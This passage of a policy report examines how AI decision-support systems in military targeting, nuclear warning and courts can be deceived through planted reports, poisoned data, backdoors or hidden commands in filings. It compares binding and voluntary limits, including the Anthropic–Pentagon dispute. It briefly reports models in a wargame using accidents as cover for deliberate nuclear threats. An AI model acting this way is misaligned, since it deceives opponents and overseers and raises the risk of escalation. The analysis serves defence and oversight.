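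The simulation also produced something close to a false signal. In 86 percent of games, an accident made a side's action more violent than it had intended, and its opponent couldn't tell the accident from a deliberate attack. Some models exploited this, for instance by using an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

None of these experiments had an outsider plant a forged intelligence report or a false radar track, which is the attack that matters most here. A military could test the effect of such an attack by running the same crisis with and without one forged report and comparing the AI's advice. The advice varies so much between runs that a few would not be enough. If the forgery doubled the share of nuclear recommendations from 10 to 20 percent, testers would need about 200 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting the change.

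### AI in nuclear warning and command

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover the final decision, but AI could still help detect launches, summarise what a rival seems to be planning, or draft the options a leader sees.

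A false summary can change how a leader reads an alarm even if the warning sensors work perfectly and a person, rather than an AI, makes the decision. Suppose an alarm is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than at other times. If the leader had put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100,000, the alarm raises that estimate to about 1 percent. But if an AI summary of planted reports had already raised the leader's estimate to 1 in 100, the same alarm raises it to 91 percent.

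The Soviet Union faced a version of this problem in the early 1980s, when the KGB, its main intelligence service, used a computer model with tens of thousands of weighted factors to judge whether the United States might be tempted to strike first. KGB officers abroad had orders to report signs of preparations for war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, said some of them sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. An adversary could have added to those reports without having access to any missiles.

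In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon partly addressed this problem by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. That is a better standard than human control of the launch alone. To meet it, someone would have to examine the original warning data and reports before the president relies on an AI summary of them.

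### What the United States and China have said

The two governments have made three statements that bear on this danger, and they differ in how firmly they exist on paper.

| Date | What they said | Written record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The White House account of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi |
| September 2026 | They would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents | Texts published by both governments |
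| November 2026 | Humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI | None for the military pledge; the US Treasury secretary described it in an interview |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both September texts. They match closely, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", but neither defines what counts as an incident. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026), a Chinese commentary published two days later, described the channel as still a concept. The two sides had not settled who decides whether a threat is serious enough to report, and China had not said who would answer on its side.

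Huxiu links the channel to the cargo ship because the governments published their texts about a week after CNN reported the near miss on 18 September. Neither government has made that link, and the timing alone is weak evidence for it.

The account of the November pledge comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes two versions in the same sentence: humans take part in "any military decisions", and AI must not be "autonomous for major military actions". An air defence system that shoots down a single drone on its own would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the pledge. China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December 2026, said only that AI should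 stay "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

Even a binding version would not have covered the cargo ship case, because humans took part at every stage. They wrote the request, forwarded the report and prepared the boarding. They also caught the error, but only after aircraft had taken off.

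### Safeguards against escalation

**Human control of nuclear use** costs little and rules out the worst design, in which a machine launches weapons on its own. But it is hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether a computer has the authority to launch. It also doesn't stop a leader from ordering a launch because of false information, so it needs the other safeguards too.

Separate warning sensors protect better against false alarms when they don't share software. Suppose a satellite and a radar each give ten false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If their faults are independent, two false alarms will overlap about once in 260 years. But if one piece of software processes both signals, a single fault or intrusion could trigger false alarms on both. If that happened once a decade, most of the benefit of two sensors would be lost. Each sensor should therefore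 have its own software and a display that can't be altered by the system that combines their signals.

Checking warnings directly against sensor data has worked before. In November 1979, American warning computers falsely showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

**A delay before responding** is easy to justify for most conventional operations. A cargo ship takes days to reach port, so spending an hour checking its manifest would do almost no harm. Missile defences can't wait, so the delay should apply to retaliation but not to shooting down an incoming weapon.

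Delay is much harder in a nuclear crisis. A missile flies between Russia and the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take less than half that time. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait until it is certain, but one that expects to lose all its weapons has a strong reason to fire first. An enemy who knows about a fixed delay may also try to strike during it. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore do more than a written rule to make waiting possible.

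**Hotlines and incident channels** are the most direct answer to a third party's deception because they let a government ask whether an event is what it seems. They fail if nobody replies. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. They also fail if a message doesn't reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia about a research rocket before launching it in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm passed.

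The new US–China channel should therefore connect duty officers who can reach the commander of an operation within minutes, and both sides should test it with unannounced calls. Officers also need a way to confirm who is speaking, such as calling back on a known line, because the Mumbai hoax was a phone call. A government can still lie through a genuine channel, so officers should ask for things they can check, such as a ship's loading records or an aircraft's change of course. However, asking would warn a real smuggler that someone is watching. In the case of the cargo ship, officials should first have checked the chatbot's claim against the original manifest, which they could have done without warning anyone.

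## Setting limits on where such systems may be used

Most of the safeguards described so far are optional. A headquarters can put expiry dates on its target records, and a court can scan filings for hidden text, but a commander or judge in a hurry can usually skip these steps unless a rule requires them.

A rule can ban a use, allow it on conditions, or require someone to disclose what happened. An official who relies on the rule needs to know whether it is binding, who must obey it, and whether its authors considered deliberate attacks or only mistakes.

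### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, sets conditions for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09 but does not ban them. The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) cites the directive's 25 January 2023 version, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate".

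Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them, although the deputy secretary can waive the requirement in urgent cases. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected do not need approval, nor do supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming fire.

The directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and it lists hacking, infiltration of the supply chain, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. None of this applies to software that only recommends targets. The directive is also an internal order. Pentagon staff must obey it, but the secretary can rewrite it, and civilians harmed by a weapon can't sue under it.

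Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. Under their proposal, one named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. The Pentagon would keep readable records of each system's reasoning, and lawyers would have to review each system as a "means or method of warfare".

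Naming one accountable person makes it harder for everyone in a long chain to assume that somebody else checked. It could also leave a junior officer to take the blame for a decision largely determined by the software and the pace of work. The named person should therefore be the commander who decides how many targets the staff must process. An adversary can still deceive an accountable commander, so the records would probably help most against such an attack, because investigators could use them to find where the false information came in.

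An extended directive would also need to define which software it covers, because almost all military software informs some decision. It could cover software that identifies targets, estimates civilian harm or recommends force, and exempt software that orders fuel. An adversary could still exploit the exempt software, for instance by falsifying a delivery record that is later used to compile a target list.

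### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

States have not agreed on whether decision support systems need a legal review under Article 36. Software that picks targets arguably shapes how an army fights as much as a missile does, but few governments would submit every map and spreadsheet for review. Article 36 also does not establish an inspector, and states rarely publish their reviews.

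A legal review can be no more reliable than the tests it draws on. Human Rights Watch argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and so are testing it in combat. It adds that data from one war may be a poor test of how a system will perform in another, and that withdrawing a faulty system later is not a sufficient safeguard. The conditions of use that lawyers examine should also include attempts to deceive the system, because armies expect their enemies to use decoys and false signals.

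Human Rights Watch also argues that the duty to take precautions limits how fast an army may act. In its view, an army that chooses a faster method can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. This argument is strong for targets chosen before a war, like those of the first day in Iran, because the attacker set the schedule, but weaker for an air defence crew under fire, because the enemy sets the pace.

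### The Red Cross and the UN talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are used against people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area and duration. The ban on unpredictable weapons is relevant to deliberate attack, since nobody can predict what a weapon will do if an adversary can steer it. For decision support, the ICRC wants software that supports human judgement instead of replacing it. Governments take the ICRC's positions seriously but don't have to follow them.

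Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a set of rules. The talks take place under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for weakening the text. The countries will "elaborate" a possible accord but have not committed to binding rules.

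Even a treaty in 2028 would probably leave out decision-support systems, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Governments discussed military AI more broadly in separate, informal UN exchanges in June 2026. For those exchanges, Human Rights Watch proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states met several conditions, such as keeping the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle.

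A series of summits on responsible military AI has produced only voluntary declarations. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not. One provision of the US-led Political Declaration of 2023, which is also voluntary, would help against an attack. Under it, states should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Human Rights Watch objects that the summits' general language about "responsibility" may obscure duties states already have under international law.

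### European and Brazilian rules for legal systems

The European Union's AI Act is binding and far more detailed, but it excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can therefore cover face recognition software when the police use it but not when the same software is used only by the military.

The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. They may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping an imminent terrorist attack, and they normally need approval from a court or independent authority first. A detention platform like Xinjiang's would be hard to justify under these rules. But a government could call such a platform a matter of national security, and the public would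 then depend on independent judges to reject that claim.

Other uses are legal under certain conditions. The "high-risk" category includes many tools that help judges interpret facts and law, as well as tools used to assess asylum claims, weigh evidence in criminal cases or decide who gets benefits. Suppliers must manage the risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. One article explicitly covers deliberate attacks, including data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model.

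That article may not help against someone who submits a false income record to a benefits agency, because the attacker hasn't exploited any weakness in the model. Software that only does simple arithmetic, as Robodebt's did, probably isn't AI under the Act. Tools that perform only a preparatory task can also fall outside the high-risk category. A supplier might argue that summarising a petition is preparatory, even though instructions hidden in the petition cause harm by corrupting the summary.

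The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for these uses. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. An agency that buys a tool now should write the Act's conditions into the contract instead of waiting for the rules to apply.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. States that ratify it must give people a way to challenge decisions that AI has substantially influenced, and consider whether some uses need a ban. The treaty excludes national defence and lets states exempt national security. Its general duties to manage risk could cover attacks on AI systems, but it does not specify any tests for them.

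Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice issued in 2025, bans courts from using AI tools whose results people can't review. It also bans tools that predict crime from someone's character or behaviour, or that rank people to judge how plausible their claims are. Courts must assess and monitor high-risk tools.

The resolution binds only the courts under the council's authority. These don't include the Supreme Court, where a lawyer hid commands in one of the petitions described earlier. The council's later technical note on hidden text addresses deliberate attacks much more directly, but courts don't have to follow it.

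### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit what customers do with a model, and a dispute in 2026 tested how much they can restrict. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic let its military customers analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

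Neither restriction prevented decision support. US forces reportedly used Claude through Maven to help identify targets in Iran, with people approving the strikes.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also warned that AI surveillance can combine scattered, harmless facts into a full picture of someone's life, a capability that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

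The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, replied that law and policy already barred the uses that worried Anthropic. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he said the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge those rules in writing and give the company a place on the military's AI ethics board. He refused an explicit ban because he thought the military had to prepare for what China might do and that one company should not set the military's rules. "You have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. Anthropic answered that the proposed wording would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will.

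Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they didn't want mass domestic surveillance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in it or in deploying autonomous weapons. They disagreed about who could hold a future government to that. A secretary can change policy alone but needs the supplier's consent to change a contract. Anthropic's terms would therefore have offered some protection against capture, but they would also have given an unelected company a say in military decisions.

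Anthropic refused the Pentagon's final terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The law she applied covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

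On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The judges applied a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their view that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that any replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

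Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

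The cases also examined whether a supplier could change or disable a model during an operation, a concern for any buyer. According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed copy, or see what the military asked it. The appeals judges pointed out that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. A fixed copy therefore protects a buyer from a supplier's change of mind until the next update.

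For the same reason, Anthropic could not enforce its two prohibitions or even tell whether the Pentagon obeyed them. A captured agency could break terms like these in secret. They would help mainly if an insider reported a violation, because the company could then point to a written promise.

### What other suppliers allow

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026. The next day it set out three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic's terms did not include the third, which comes closer than any other limit set by these suppliers to covering the legal decisions discussed earlier.

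OpenAI's published contract wording is looser than the red lines. It allows all lawful purposes and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement but does not always require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI replies that later changes to laws and policies would not loosen the contract, because it refers to them as they stood at signing. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract after a breach. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public has no proof the limits hold.

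OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, not on weapons, and it operates and can update the safety software around them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances also work with the government. These arrangements could reveal some misuse, but they also give OpenAI the kind of access that the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. An insider at OpenAI, or a hacker who broke into the safety software, might use it to block a legitimate request. Keeping a model in the cloud also doesn't prevent it from ranking targets for a person to approve.

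Other companies have relaxed their rules. In February 2025, Google revised its principles to remove a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Meta had barred military use of its downloadable Llama models but made an exception for US national security agencies in November 2024. Suppliers of downloadable models are even less likely to notice a breach, because anyone can run a copy privately.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank close to the administration, argues that a supplier makes military operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a fair objection to a company that wants to approve individual missions, but it has less force against a restriction that both sides know before they sign a contract, because the military can plan around it or buy from another supplier.

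### Outside audits under the White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

On 3 December the companies and the administration set the first deadlines. They include hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The article quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

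If a company lets outside auditors see its training data and its records of who changed a model, they might find poisoned documents or an insider's tampering before a customer receives the model. Buyers can't do this themselves. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who asks awkward questions, so a military buyer should ask to see the findings and ask what the auditor was not allowed to examine.

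The accord covers the companies that make the models but not the armies and agencies that use them. Palantir, which builds Maven, did not sign it. An audit of a language model would not reveal that a target database still lists a school as a naval base.

### A ban, conditions or few limits

The first argument for a ban is that no test can rule out a backdoor. According to Human Rights Watch, simulations and trials also give only a partial picture of how an AI system fails. If nobody can show that a targeting system will resist an attack, civilians bear the risk that it won't. A moratorium would at least put the burden of proof on the people who want to use the system.

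The best argument against a complete moratorium is that the older methods kill civilians too. A moratorium could also stop forces from using software that compares old target records with new images, and such software might have saved the school in Minab. It would also be hard to verify, because an inspector who sees a target list can't easily tell whether a person or a machine first proposed the names on it. Narrower bans are easier to defend. For instance, a state could refuse to put people on a strike list because of a behaviour score alone, but still use software to look for signs that a building is civilian.

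Conditions on use keep the benefits while addressing particular weaknesses. An army can require a second source with a different origin, and a benefits agency can require evidence from an employer before it stops a payment. One objection is that officials under pressure tend to treat conditions as paperwork. Commanders reportedly went ahead with old intelligence before the Minab strike despite warnings, and American immigration authorities exempted dozens of AI uses from safeguards for high-impact systems. Conditions work best when the software blocks the next step until someone meets them, and when an official outside the unit approves exceptions.

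Opponents of strict limits argue that a rival who ignores them will act faster. The Pentagon official Michael made this argument about China, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported his view that existing laws and regulations on surveillance and autonomy were enough. The argument about speed deserves most weight in air defence, where a delay of a few seconds can lead to the loss of a ship. Governments also can't easily check whether a rival keeps a promise about software.

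But many of the limits make a system harder to fool, which helps its owner whatever a rival does. An army that strikes decoys wastes its missiles, and one that bombs a school because of a planted record may lose allies. China's military has warned its commanders against relying too much on AI. Rivalry is a reason to exempt some urgent defensive uses from delays, but it gives little reason to drop logging or source checks for targets chosen days ahead. It gives even less reason to loosen limits on courts and benefits agencies, which aren't competing with an enemy.

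### Logs, incident reports and the power to suspend

All these limits work only if somebody notices when a system breaks them. Under the EU's high-risk rules, agencies will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Suppliers will have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if somebody may have died as a result. An agency that thinks a tool presents a serious risk will have to suspend it and tell the supplier and the regulator. No international rule imposes comparable duties on armed forces.

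Six months is too short a time to keep logs of many legal decisions. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and some people learned of an error long after the agency made it. Agencies should keep logs for as long as a person can challenge the decision. The log of a strike should be kept until any investigation ends.

Someone who captures a system can delete its logs, so a copy should go automatically to an office that the system's owner doesn't control, such as an inspector general or a court. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores. An independent inspector with clearance could see them without giving a private company a view of military operations. But a second copy gives spies another place to steal secrets from.

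Incident reports should include near misses. The mistaken intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship harmed nobody, but a report on how the chatbot's claim got through could help every other unit that uses a similar tool. Units should report a suspected attack before they can prove intent. An adversary may learn from a public report that an attack worked, so the military could warn other users immediately and publish the details later.

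A system is hard to suspend once people depend on it. In March 2026 the Pentagon called Claude a significant supply chain risk, yet gave its offices up to 180 days to remove it. Michael told CBS News that nobody would remove software in use until the department had an alternative. At the pace of the Iran campaign, 180 days would cover more than 61,000 targets, so removal would have been far too slow if the model had really contained a backdoor.

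Whoever approves a system should require a fallback that staff have practised using, even if it handles fewer cases. The power to suspend the system should belong to an official whose career doesn't depend on the number of strikes or closed cases. That official should be able to stop one model, data source or type of target and leave the rest running, so that an enemy gains less by faking an incident.

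### What the limits cover

The table compares the limits by the four routes to harm: planting a false input, corrupting the model, capturing the system and provoking a conflict.

| Limit | Kind and force | False input | Corrupted model | Capture | Provocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Conditions; binding inside the Pentagon | Tests against decoys, for weapons only | Tests, for weapons only | No; the secretary can rewrite it | Partly, for weapons only |
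| Rosen and Anderson-Samways' extension | Conditions; proposed | Closer review of targets | Testing, and records for investigators | A named person to hold responsible | Little |
| Legal review of weapons | Condition; binding on parties to the Protocol | If reviewers consider deception | If reviewers consider tampering | No | Little |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Bans and conditions; under discussion until 2028 | Not for decision support | Not for decision support | Only if the state obeys | Slows weapons that act alone |
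| Moratorium on AI targeting | Ban; proposed | Removes the software but not the false record | Yes, while it lasts | Only if the state obeys | Removes AI target recommendations |
| Military AI declarations | Conditions; voluntary | General promises | General promises | No | General promises |
| EU AI Act | Bans and conditions; binding on civilian uses | Inputs designed to mislead a model, but few ordinary false records | Yes, for high-risk tools | Bans some uses; exempts national security | No |
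| Council of Europe treaty | Conditions; binding on states that ratify, once in force | A right to challenge decisions | General duty to manage risk | Depends on independent courts | No |
| Brazilian court rules | Bans and conditions; binding on most courts | Separate advice on hidden text | Monitoring of high-risk tools | Bans some scoring of people | No |
| Suppliers' terms | Bans on some uses; binding by contract | No | Little | Some uses, if the supplier learns of them | No |
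| White House accord | Audits and internal controls; voluntary | No | Possibly, through outside audits | No | No |
| Logs, incident reports and suspension | Disclosure and conditions; binding in the EU from December 2027, for civilian high-risk tools | Shorten the attack | Shorten the attack | Only if outsiders hold the logs | May come too late |
| **What none covers** | | A believable false record in a military target database | A rare trigger that every test misses | A government that rewrites the rules and ignores its courts | A third party that deceives two states' decision support systems at once |
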